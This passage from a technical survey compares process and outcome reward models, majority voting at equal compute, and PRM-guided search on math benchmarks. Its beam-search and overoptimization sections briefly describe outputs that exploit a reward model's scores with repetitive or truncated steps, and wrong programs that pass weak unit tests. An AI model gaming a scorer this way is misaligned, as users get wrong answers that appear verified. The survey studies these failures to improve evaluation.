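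The experimental support is mixed. Both PRMs fell behind the ORMs as the number of steps in a solution increased. Across 14 subjects, the correlation between a verifier's gain over majority voting and the average solution length was −0.61 for the generative PRM and −0.06 for the PRM classifier, compared with 0.40 and 0.32 for the two ORMs. With so few subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 in either direction could easily be due to chance, so only the generative PRM's is clear.

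Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs wrongly reject solutions that recover from a mistake. They tested this on the 521 ProcessBench solutions discussed earlier (15.3% of the total) that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. PRMs judged these much less accurately than ORMs did. Some of these solutions do recover, but others reach the answer by luck or contain a harmless error. Step labels train a PRM to reject these solutions, but the test counts each rejection as a mistake because it treats any solution with a right answer as correct.

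However, the ORMs did much worse when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so their scores depended on more than whether the final answer was right.

### Step scores from outcome labels

An ORM can also provide step scores. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on final answers, then applies it to partial solutions, where its score estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. It uses the relative change in this score after a step, such as a 50% drop from 0.80 to 0.40, to label the first error, then trains a PRM on the labels.

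Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, showed how to skip the labeling stage. They call the result an implicit PRM. It uses two copies of a language model, a fixed one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and one in training, $\pi_\theta$. The score of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $p$ is

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}$$

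Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the rest. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into one term per step:

$$R(y) = \sum_{i} r_i$$

Each $r_i$ is the log-ratio step score introduced earlier. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a step that training made twice as likely scores $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.035, and a step that it made half as likely scores about −0.035.

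The running total of these scores has a useful interpretation. After $t$ steps it equals

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid p,\, s_{\le t})}\left[e^{R(y)/\beta}\right]$$

$e^{R(y)/\beta}$ is $\pi_\theta$'s probability for the whole solution divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s. Averaging it over possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, cancels those probabilities and leaves $\pi_\theta$'s, which sum to 1. The average therefore equals the ratio for the steps already written.

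$q_t$ is a kind of average of the final score over all possible continuations, weighted toward the best ones. It approaches the ordinary mean when $\beta$ is large and the maximum when $\beta$ is small. These limits resemble soft and hard Monte Carlo labels, respectively. A step's score is the change in $q_t$, so it measures whether the step improved the solution's prospects, not whether the step is correct.

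The equation holds for any two language models, even if neither has learned any mathematics. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the solution score, but the accuracy of both depends on training.

Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems. They tested the PRMs by best-of-n on MATH with three policy models, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The implicit PRMs beat six released reward models and the researchers' own versions of Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV. Further training on Math-Shepherd step labels did not improve them.

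These tests measured only how well the models choose answers. EurusPRM-Stage2, which was trained only on whole-solution labels, provides some evidence on locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested it on solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. It found more of the wrong steps than Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, but far fewer than the PRM trained on human labels. A model can therefore learn as much about errors from outcome labels as from some Monte Carlo labels.

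Newer methods connect process and outcome signals in other ways. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes RL Tango, which trains a generative PRM by reinforcement learning with only outcome-based rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* trains on both process and outcome labels, which improved error location in the experiment described earlier.

### Whether outcome labels are inherently harder to learn from

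If outcome labels contain enough information to recover step scores, the gap between PRMs and ORMs might come from the training methods. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) make this argument in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. They compare a process setting, where the learner receives a reward for each step, with an outcome setting, where it receives only the total.

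Their method looks for a function $\hat{r}$ that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the estimates. For a new policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected total reward and $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ the value predicted from the estimates. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

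Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and step, between how often the new policy takes that step from that state and how often the old policy did.

If many attempts pass through the same state and then diverge, a large error in the step rewards before that state would give the right totals only if every continuation cancelled it. The totals would therefore fit well only if the estimates before and after the state were nearly right, up to a constant.

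$C$ compares single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose the new policy takes each of 20 steps with probability 0.5 and the old one did so with probability 0.25. The ratio for the whole attempt is $2^{20}$, about a million, but the ratio for each step can be as low as 2 if different paths lead to the same states. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, except for factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors can still be large, since under this bound doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same error.

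The result assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the recorded attempts cover what the new policy does, and that the current state contains everything relevant to what follows. The last assumption is a problem for language models because the state is usually the entire text so far. Once two solutions diverge, they never reach the same state again, so the step ratio becomes as large as the ratio for whole attempts. Jia and colleagues concede this for the usual token-by-token setup when they discuss a related training method.

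The theory also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. PRM and ORM labels don't satisfy this assumption, because a solution can have a wrong step and a right answer. Even unlimited outcome labels can't reveal an error that never affects the final answer. The theorem is therefore about training a policy to get high rewards, and doesn't show that outcome labels can teach a verifier to find every wrong step.

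A second theorem in the paper shows that, when step rewards are estimated from completions, rewarding the change in expected success at each step leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding expected success itself can favor a worse policy. In an invented example of this difference, both solutions start with a 0.5 chance of success.

| Solution | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
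|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in a wrong answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Ends in a right answer | 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

If each step is scored by the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point, adding up the scores rewards a wrong solution for looking promising along the way. If each step is scored by how much it changes that chance, the scores always add up to the final result minus the starting chance. Yuan and colleagues score steps in this second way.

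### What differs besides the type of label

Labels for a PRM often take more computation than labels for an ORM, which affects comparisons between the two. They need not take more human effort. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) points this out for its own PRM and ORM, since Monte Carlo labels require only an answer key. But labeling a ten-step solution with eight completions per step takes 80 completions, while an ORM needs only a check of the final answer. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting step labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Comparing the two on equal numbers of solutions therefore favors the PRM, since equal computation would give the ORM far more data.

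Running time also differs, though more between generative models and classifiers than between ORMs and PRMs. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the generative ORM took more than 100 times as long per solution as either classifier. The generative PRM took about half as long as the generative ORM because it stopped at the first error it found.

The base model can change how an ORM compares with other methods. In the same study's mathematics tests, the ORM classifier did worse than majority voting when the base model had 1.5 billion parameters. A weak ORM result may therefore be due to a small base model as much as to a lack of step labels.

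Only the PRM needs a rule for aggregating step scores, and its lead in the 2023 result depended little on which rule was used. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as correct or as wrong, and the four versions scored between 77.4% and 78.2%.

The ability being tested matters more. Most of these comparisons score verifiers on final-answer correctness, which is what an ORM learns to predict. In the Qwen3-4B experiment described earlier, final-answer labels gave better best-of-n results, and human step labels gave better error location.

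## Reranking against majority voting at equal compute

Choosing among solutions with a PRM takes more compute than majority voting, because a second model has to process every solution. Published comparisons usually use the same number of solutions for both methods, which ignores this extra compute. With equal compute, majority voting could use more solutions, sometimes more than ten times as many.

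### When the most common answer is right

Majority voting is the main baseline because it needs no verifier. It works when the policy model gives the right answer more often than any other. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a solution ends in the right answer, and let $p_2, \dots, p_K$ be the probabilities of the wrong answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that if $p_1$ is larger than all the others, a vote over $N$ solutions satisfies

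$$P(\text{vote is right}) \ge 1 - \sum_{k=2}^{K} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

This bound approaches 1 as $N$ grows. If some wrong answer $k$ is more likely than the right one, then

$$P(\text{vote is right}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

which approaches 0.

Suppose a model's solutions reach the right answer 50% of the time, one wrong answer 20% of the time, and three other wrong answers 10% of the time each. A majority vote over 64 solutions is then right at least 98.6% of the time. If the right answer has 20% and a wrong one has 50%, the vote is right at most 1.3% of the time, although a single solution would be right 20% of the time.

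As the number of solutions grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, saw it level off at around 128 solutions on MATH problems.

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, sampled 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Majority voting was reliable when the right answer appeared more than 60 times and often failed when it appeared fewer than 20 times. Using a PRM fixed some of those failures but also replaced some correct majority answers with wrong ones. All 128 solutions were right for more than half of the problems, and none were right for about 100, so the choice of method could change the result on fewer than 150. The count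 of about 100 looks high, because Zhang and colleagues used the same policy model and found at least one right answer among only eight solutions for 92% of MATH problems. The program that compares answers may have marked some right ones wrong.

Voting also does badly when a problem has many right answers, because they split the vote. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), voting was about as accurate as a single attempt on CountDown, a number game that often has several solutions. Taking a majority vote over a verifier's repeated judgments has a similar weakness if the verifier's errors are systematic. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), this lowered the score of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, from 76.3% to 32.0% on one checking task.

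### What a score costs

Computation is again roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Let the policy model have $P_\pi$ parameters and write $T_\pi$ tokens per solution, and let the scorer have $P_v$ parameters and process $T_v$ tokens per solution. Best-of-$n$ then costs as much as a majority vote over $m$ solutions, where

$$m = n\left(1 + \frac{P_v T_v}{P_\pi T_\pi}\right)$$

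A step classifier reads each solution once, so $T_v$ is roughly equal to $T_\pi$ and only the model sizes matter. For verifiers that write out checks, Singhi and colleagues use a version of this formula in which the policy and verifier are the same size. If each check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution and the verifier writes $V$ checks per solution, the compute needed to generate and check $S$ solutions is proportional to $S(1 + \lambda V)$. They set $\lambda$ to 2 for their trained verifiers because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution.

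| Policy model | Scorer | Scoring cost relative to writing | Vote that costs as much as best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 7B classifier | 0.1 | 9 |
| 7B | 7B classifier | 1 | 16 |
| 7B | 72B classifier | 10.3 | 90 |
| 8B | 8B verifier, one written check | 2 | 24 |
| 8B | 8B verifier, 32 written checks | 64 | 520 |

A model processes existing text faster than it generates new text, so operation counts can overstate how long a classifier takes to run. Yuan and colleagues measured GPU time and found a smaller saving than this suggests. Scoring with ordinary reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters took about 101% as long as generating solutions with a 7B policy model, 71% as long with an 8B model and 11% as long with a 70B model. These percentages come from the published totals, which do not match the separate figures for scoring. They generated solutions with vLLM, a library built for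 fast generation, but scored them with a more general library, so better scoring software might save more time.

The implicit PRM runs two models, one of them a reference model, and took twice as long as an ordinary reward model. Dropping the reference model removes the extra time, and this reduced accuracy little or not at all when the implicit PRM was trained from a model that had already undergone preference training.

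Some studies of computation omit scoring altogether. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026), for example, leaves the reward model's cost out of its figures for best-of-n.

### From equal samples to equal compute

In best-of-8 tests by Zhang and colleagues, only the team's two released PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The 7B model scored 67.6% and the 72B model scored 69.3%. The other nine PRMs in the study would probably fall further behind at equal compute, because the compute used for scoring could generate at least some additional solutions for the vote.

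The 72B model's lead may come as much from its size as from its step labels. Its largest gain over voting was 7.3 points, on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU STEM. The ORM of the same size gained 4.9 points there, and the 7B PRM gained only 0.7. A larger scorer may encode more scientific knowledge than the 7B policy model. The compute for best-of-8 with the 72B scorer could instead generate about nine solutions from a 72B policy model, which is another baseline worth testing.

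At equal compute, the 7B PRM should be compared with majority voting over 16 solutions, and the 72B PRM with voting over about 90. The study's main comparison reports voting accuracy only for eight solutions. Voting would have to gain 1.4 points between 8 and 16 solutions to match the 7B PRM, and 3.1 points between 8 and about 90 to match the 72B PRM.

The result for eight solutions can't settle this, because adding votes can either raise or lower accuracy. Suppose each solution to a problem has a 45% chance of reaching the right answer and a 35% chance of reaching one particular wrong answer, with the rest scattered. A vote is then right about 62% of the time with 8 solutions, 67% with 16 and 86% with 90. If the two probabilities are swapped, those figures become 38%, 33% and 14%. Extra votes therefore help overall only if the right answer leads on more of the close problems than a wrong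 one does.

Lightman et al.'s (2023) PRM is more likely to keep its lead over majority voting at equal compute. The PRM and the policy model were fine-tuned from the same base model, so scoring the solutions roughly doubled the compute. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions, so giving majority voting twice as many would probably not have eliminated it.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting outperformed best-of-n for both reasoning and non-reasoning models on MATH, AIME and GPQA. Majority voting also beat methods in which a model revises its answer or several models work together. Some of the revision results are noisy because the researchers ran those methods only once.

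### When written checks overtake voting

Singhi and colleagues compared reranking with majority voting at equal compute. They varied the number of solutions and the number of written checks per solution, and used the average verdict to pick a solution. Their verifier judges whole solutions rather than steps, so it is a generative ORM in some of the tests and a prompted critic in the others.

With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched majority voting on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. But each checked solution took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one, so the total compute was about 16 times higher. Across all the combinations of solutions and checks tested, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match it.

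| Policy model and benchmark | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Larger gain, with its compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | Nearly double the accuracy at 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | Prompted | Not stated | 2.5% at 256× |
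| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

The multiples are relative to the compute at which voting reached its best accuracy. Below that point, generating more solutions was a better use of compute than checking them. Above it, extra votes added almost nothing, while checks still helped. On the hardest MATH problems, the verifier's accuracy was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms.

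The size of the gains is uncertain because the tests were small. The MATH sample had 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8 percentage points is about five problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Voting did better at low budgets in all six settings, which is stronger evidence than any single figure.

Better verifiers should overtake majority voting at smaller compute budgets. A trained verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted model of the same kind needed. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew with compute as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With 16 times the budget, the best allocation therefore has about 4.9 times as many solutions and about 2.9 times as many checks of each.

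QwQ-32B was the only reasoning model in the study, and no 2026 work appears to have repeated the comparison with newer ones. The closest study is *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters using equal numbers of tokens. Repeated sampling beat Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticizes and revises its own work. The paper also cites earlier reports that trained reward models often fail to beat voting, but mentions one trained self-verifier that beat it at 7 billion parameters.

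Reasoning models can also use the same compute to think longer before answering. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compared this with checking an answer afterward and found longer initial reasoning more efficient on the mathematics problems it tested. It did not compare either approach with voting.

### Combining votes and scores

Weighted voting can succeed where the majority is wrong. Let $\mu_k$ be the average PRM score of solutions that end in answer $k$, with answer 1 again the right one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed scores, weighted voting approaches certainty as the number of solutions grows if

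$$p_1 \mu_1 > p_k \mu_k \quad \text{for every wrong answer } k$$

With enough samples, weighted voting is almost certain to fail if a wrong answer has a larger product of probability and average score than the right answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 20% and an average score of 0.9, for a product of 0.18. A wrong answer with a probability of 50% and an average score of 0.3 has a product of 0.15, so weighted voting eventually picks the right answer. If the wrong answer averages 0.4 instead, its product is 0.20 and weighted voting eventually picks it. The rarer the right answer, the more the PRM's scores have to separate it from the others. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that voting after the fact can fail when the policy model rarely or never produces a correct solution.

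Yuan and colleagues found that weighted voting with their implicit PRMs beat both majority voting and best-of-n, on average across several sample counts and three policy models. Two of their training methods produced PRMs that lost to majority voting when used alone but beat it when their scores weighted the votes. Of all the PRMs, the one trained with an ordinary classification loss performed best with weighted voting, and it was one of these two.

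*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that weighted voting can fail even when the scorer gives each answer its true reward, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and appears in 20% of samples, while a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and appears in 45%. The weighted totals, divided by the number of samples, approach 0.20 and 0.225, so the mediocre answer wins even when the user samples many solutions. In mathematics, a perfect verifier would avoid this failure by scoring every wrong answer 0. Real PRMs often give wrong solutions middling scores, which can cause the same failure.

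Di and colleagues' alternative, Best-of-Majority, discards answers that the policy model gives too rarely, since a scorer is more likely to be wrong about them, and picks the highest-scoring answer among the rest. They prove that no selection rule has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

The test of the rule used 500 MATH problems with 500 solutions each, a 4B policy model, and a 7B reward model that scores whole solutions. Each answer's score was the average score of all solutions that reached it.

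| Rule | Minimum occurrences of an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 1 | 83.6% |
| Best-of-Majority | 2 | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority | 3 | 86.8% |
| Best-of-Majority | 8 | 87.4% |
| Majority voting | None | 86.4% |

The best version solved 19 more problems than choosing by score alone, and discarding answers that occurred only once accounted for 12 of them. Its lead over majority voting is only five problems, and the table reports several cutoffs on the same test problems, so this lead is weak evidence. The AIME 2024 curves allow a rough comparison at equal compute, since Best-of-Majority with 500 solutions uses about as much compute as a vote over 1,375. Best-of-Majority beat voting at every sample count from 200 up, while voting accuracy stayed similarly low from 100 to 2,000 solutions. Extra votes would therefore not have closed the gap, though the benchmark has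 only 30 problems.

Han and colleagues use a hybrid rule that returns the most common answer if at least half of the solutions agree on it. Otherwise, it returns the answer of the solution with the highest minimum step score from the PRM. This can save compute because the PRM runs only on problems where no answer reaches half of the votes. If those are 20% of problems, and the PRM and policy model are both 7B, the PRM adds 20% to the average compute. Best-of-8 should then be compared with a majority vote over about 10 solutions, instead of the 16 that would match its compute if the PRM scored every problem.

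A second rule in the same study gives each answer $a$ a combined score,

$$s(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{m}_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{f}_a$$

Here $\hat{m}_a$ is the answer's average PRM score and $\hat{f}_a$ is its frequency, both rescaled so that the lowest value among the answers is 0 and the highest is 1. One drawback is that if there are only two different answers and the PRM prefers the less common one, they tie at 0.5.

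With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy model, both rules beat majority voting and PRM selection for all three PRMs, on MATH and on a set of altered grade-school problems. They were less useful with GPT-4o on the grade-school set, where voting was much worse than PRM selection for two of the PRMs and adding the votes brought no improvement. Han and colleagues conclude that combining voting with a PRM works best when voting is at least about as accurate as the PRM. These comparisons used equal numbers of solutions, not equal compute.

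At modest compute budgets, combining votes with a classifier's scores can also work better than generative verification, in which a model writes out its checks. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found an advantage of 6.1% at $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations and 2.5% at $10^{16}$. For a 32B model, the smaller budget allows about 78,000 tokens, enough for only a few long reasoning traces. When the researchers measured the budget by running time instead, the combinations stayed ahead below 22.5 minutes.

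### What a fair comparison reports

Readers can match compute only if a study reports the number of solutions, the sizes of the policy model and scorer, and the number of tokens each model processes per solution. If the scorer runs only on close votes, the study should also report the share of problems on which it runs. Running times are also useful if the study names the software and hardware.

The voting curve should extend at least to the number of solutions that could be generated with the compute used for the PRM's selection, and preferably to the point where it levels off. For the Qwen PRMs, this would mean reporting votes over 16 and about 90 solutions alongside the vote over 8. Researchers can estimate the whole curve by drawing smaller samples from one pool of solutions, without scoring any of them.

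## What happens when search relies on the scores at large budgets

A larger budget produces more candidates, so the highest PRM score among them goes up. Accuracy rises with it only if the highest-scoring candidates are mostly correct. Errors among the top scores have many more chances to affect the result in a search than in best-of-n, because a search uses the scores at every step, while best-of-n uses them once, on finished solutions.

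### How a search discards a right solution

Suppose a beam search on the fraction problem keeps two partial solutions and draws four next steps for each. Both partial solutions have reached 5x = 2(3x − 7). Of the eight new steps, five correctly give 5x = 6x − 14 and three give 5x = 6x − 7. If the PRM scores two of the wrong steps highest, the search keeps those two and drops all five correct ones. Every later candidate then builds on the wrong equation.

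The same mistake does less harm in best-of-8. All eight solutions run to the end, so the five correct ones are still available, and the PRM can also use later steps and final answers to rank the eight.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from a MATH problem in which Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B misled the search by giving 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct alternative.

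Small error rates add up over a long solution. If each selection has a 5% chance of dropping the last good partial solution, a ten-step search keeps one to the end only $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the time. Song, Ma and colleagues prove a related bound on expected accuracy after $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Acc}_T] \le V_0 - T \varepsilon \rho \Delta$$

Here $V_0$ is the chance of success at the start, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step's candidates include one unlike the PRM's training data. When that happens, the PRM picks the wrong candidate with probability at least $\rho$, and each wrong pick lowers the chance of success by at least $\Delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the chance of success falls by at least 10 percentage points over 10 steps and 20 over 20 steps. The bound doesn't count wrong picks that later steps fully repair.

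Other kinds of search prune less abruptly. Lookahead search continues each candidate for a few more steps before scoring it, so the score reflects where the step leads. Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scored partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it can return to a branch it left earlier.

In each iteration, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) follows high-scoring branches from the root, with some preference for rarely visited ones, and adds new steps at the end of the branch it reaches. The policy model then finishes the solution, and the PRM's score for the result updates the average score of every step on the path. MCTS can return to a neglected branch, but the PRM's scores still determine where most of the budget goes.

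### A ceiling for yes-or-no verifiers

The simplest case is best-of-n with a verifier that only accepts or rejects whole solutions. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy model's solutions to a problem are right. The verifier accepts a share $a$ of the wrong solutions (its false-positive rate) and rejects a share $b$ of the right ones (its false-negative rate). The share of all solutions that it accepts is then

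$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

where the first term counts right solutions and the second counts wrong ones. All accepted solutions tie, so best-of-n picks one of them at random. With many samples at least one is almost certain to pass, and accuracy approaches

$$A_\infty = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

For a finite $n$, the verifier rejects everything with probability $(1-s)^n$, and the pick is then a random rejected solution:

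$$A_n = A_\infty\left[1 - (1-s)^n\right] + \frac{pb}{1-s}(1-s)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0$, the ceiling is 0.2/0.44, or 0.45. Accuracy is 0.20 with one sample, 0.31 with two, 0.41 with four and 0.45 with eight. Going from eight samples to a thousand adds less than half a percentage point, because each accepted solution has only a 45% chance of being right.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, give the same ceiling for $b = 0$ and conclude that false negatives only slow convergence. Their theorem proves this for $a = 0$, where no wrong solution passes. In that case, rejecting half of the right solutions lowers accuracy at $n = 8$ from 83% to 62%, but more samples make up the difference. If $a$ is 0.3, however, the same rejection rate lowers the ceiling from 45% to 29%.

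The ceiling is easier to interpret as odds:

$$\frac{A_\infty}{1-A_\infty} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-b}{a}$$

Halving the share of right solutions that pass, $1 - b$, lowers the ceiling by the same amount as doubling the share of wrong ones that pass, $a$. A stricter threshold therefore raises the ceiling only if it cuts $a$ by a larger proportion than it cuts $1 - b$.

### Resampling code until it passes

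Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this kind of ceiling for code. They used the unit tests from two programming benchmarks as verifiers, then used much larger test suites to check which passing programs were correct. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

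Among programs that passed, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a 2026 paper on dividing compute between sampling and checking, reports that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often. The two findings are compatible because the share of passing programs that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 29% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 7% of the strong model's.

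Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong one that passed a value of $-c$, and no passing program a value of 0. A passing program that is right with probability $q$ then has a positive expected value only if

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 4$, at least 80% of passing programs must be correct to break even. At this setting, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though the calculation did not penalize the computation used by extra attempts. The models usually found a passing program for easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where passing programs were more often wrong.

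The net value fell in this experiment, but the share of tasks solved did not, because the model made another attempt only if no earlier one had passed.

### How accuracy can fall

If a yes-or-no verifier is better than chance, drawing more samples raises best-of-n accuracy on a problem until it levels off. Accuracy can fall only if some wrong solutions score higher than the right ones.

Suppose 40% of the policy model's solutions are right, 59% are wrong with low scores, and 1% are wrong but get the highest scores of all. Best-of-n picks a right solution if the sample contains none of that 1% and at least one right solution:

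$$A_n = 0.99^n - 0.59^n$$

| Samples | Yes-or-no verifier from the ceiling example | Verifier with 1% top-scored errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 63% |
| 4 | 41% | 84% |
| 8 | 45% | 91% |
| 32 | 45% | 72% |
| 100 | 45% | 37% |
| 256 | 45% | 8% |

Accuracy peaks at eight samples. After that, extra samples mostly increase the chance of drawing one of the wrong solutions that score highest. If those solutions only tied with the correct ones, accuracy would level off at 0.40/0.41, or about 98%, instead of falling.

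This verifier orders 98% of pairs of right and wrong solutions correctly, so an ordinary ranking test would barely show the problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) makes this criticism of the usual measures for reward models, such as preference accuracy and average margin. A model can do well on them even if its best-of-n performance peaks at a small budget and then declines, because best-of-n depends on a smaller and smaller set of top scores as n grows.

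This kind of decline is called overoptimization. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaked early and then fell as the number of samples per question increased from 2 to 48, while the reward of the chosen answers kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a similar rise and fall on GSM8K. The MMLU-Pro test used a general reward model that scores whole responses, so it is only indirect evidence about PRMs.

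Performance does not always decline at large budgets. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on human labels outperformed majority voting by a growing margin as the number of solutions increased to 1,860.

### Beam search at growing budgets

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of PRM-guided search. It tested search on 500 MATH problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. With a budget of $N$, the beam search considered $N$ candidates at each step, and weighted voting chose among the $N$ finished answers.

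Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew toward 256, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search, which searches hardest for high scores, generally did worst at the same budget, though it used part of that budget to generate extra steps.

Some outputs suggest that the search was exploiting the PRM. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others had only one or two steps.

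The effect depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the policy model solved each problem. On the two easiest of five levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method helped much. They suggest that the PRM already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so searching for higher scores mainly amplifies its remaining mistakes. On harder problems, the policy model rarely finds a correct solution on its own, so guidance helps more.

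In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a much larger reversal. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy model writes independent solutions without guidance. They measured coverage, also called pass@n, which doesn't require selecting a final answer.

On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. It had fallen behind by the time each produced 16, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. The next table shows its lead in coverage on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the policy model.

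| Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The comparison gave search an advantage, because search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. But Yu and colleagues trained their PRMs on the *Math-Shepherd* dataset and found its labels noisy and sometimes missing, so search might have lost by less with a better PRM.

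Search helped on fairly hard problems in one study and lost most on them in the other, probably in large part because the studies used different measures. Repeated sampling may produce one right solution to a hard problem among 32 samples. This counts fully toward coverage, but a user benefits only if the PRM selects that solution. Coverage matters most when something more reliable than a PRM, such as a proof checker, makes the final choice.

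Yu and colleagues studied where searches fail when they are guided by an outcome value model, which learns from final answers to predict the chance of success. They counted a partial solution as promising if its hard Monte Carlo label was 1. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the policy model had produced promising partial solutions, but the value model had dropped them all. Giving the value model more candidates helped little and sometimes made the result worse.

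They also tried choosing candidates at random, with better odds for those with higher scores. In the most random setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. On MATH, this setting kept at least one promising candidate 6.1 points more often than taking the top scores did. Random selection may have helped by keeping a more varied set, since the highest-scored candidates can be near copies of each other.

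### Tree search against best-of-8

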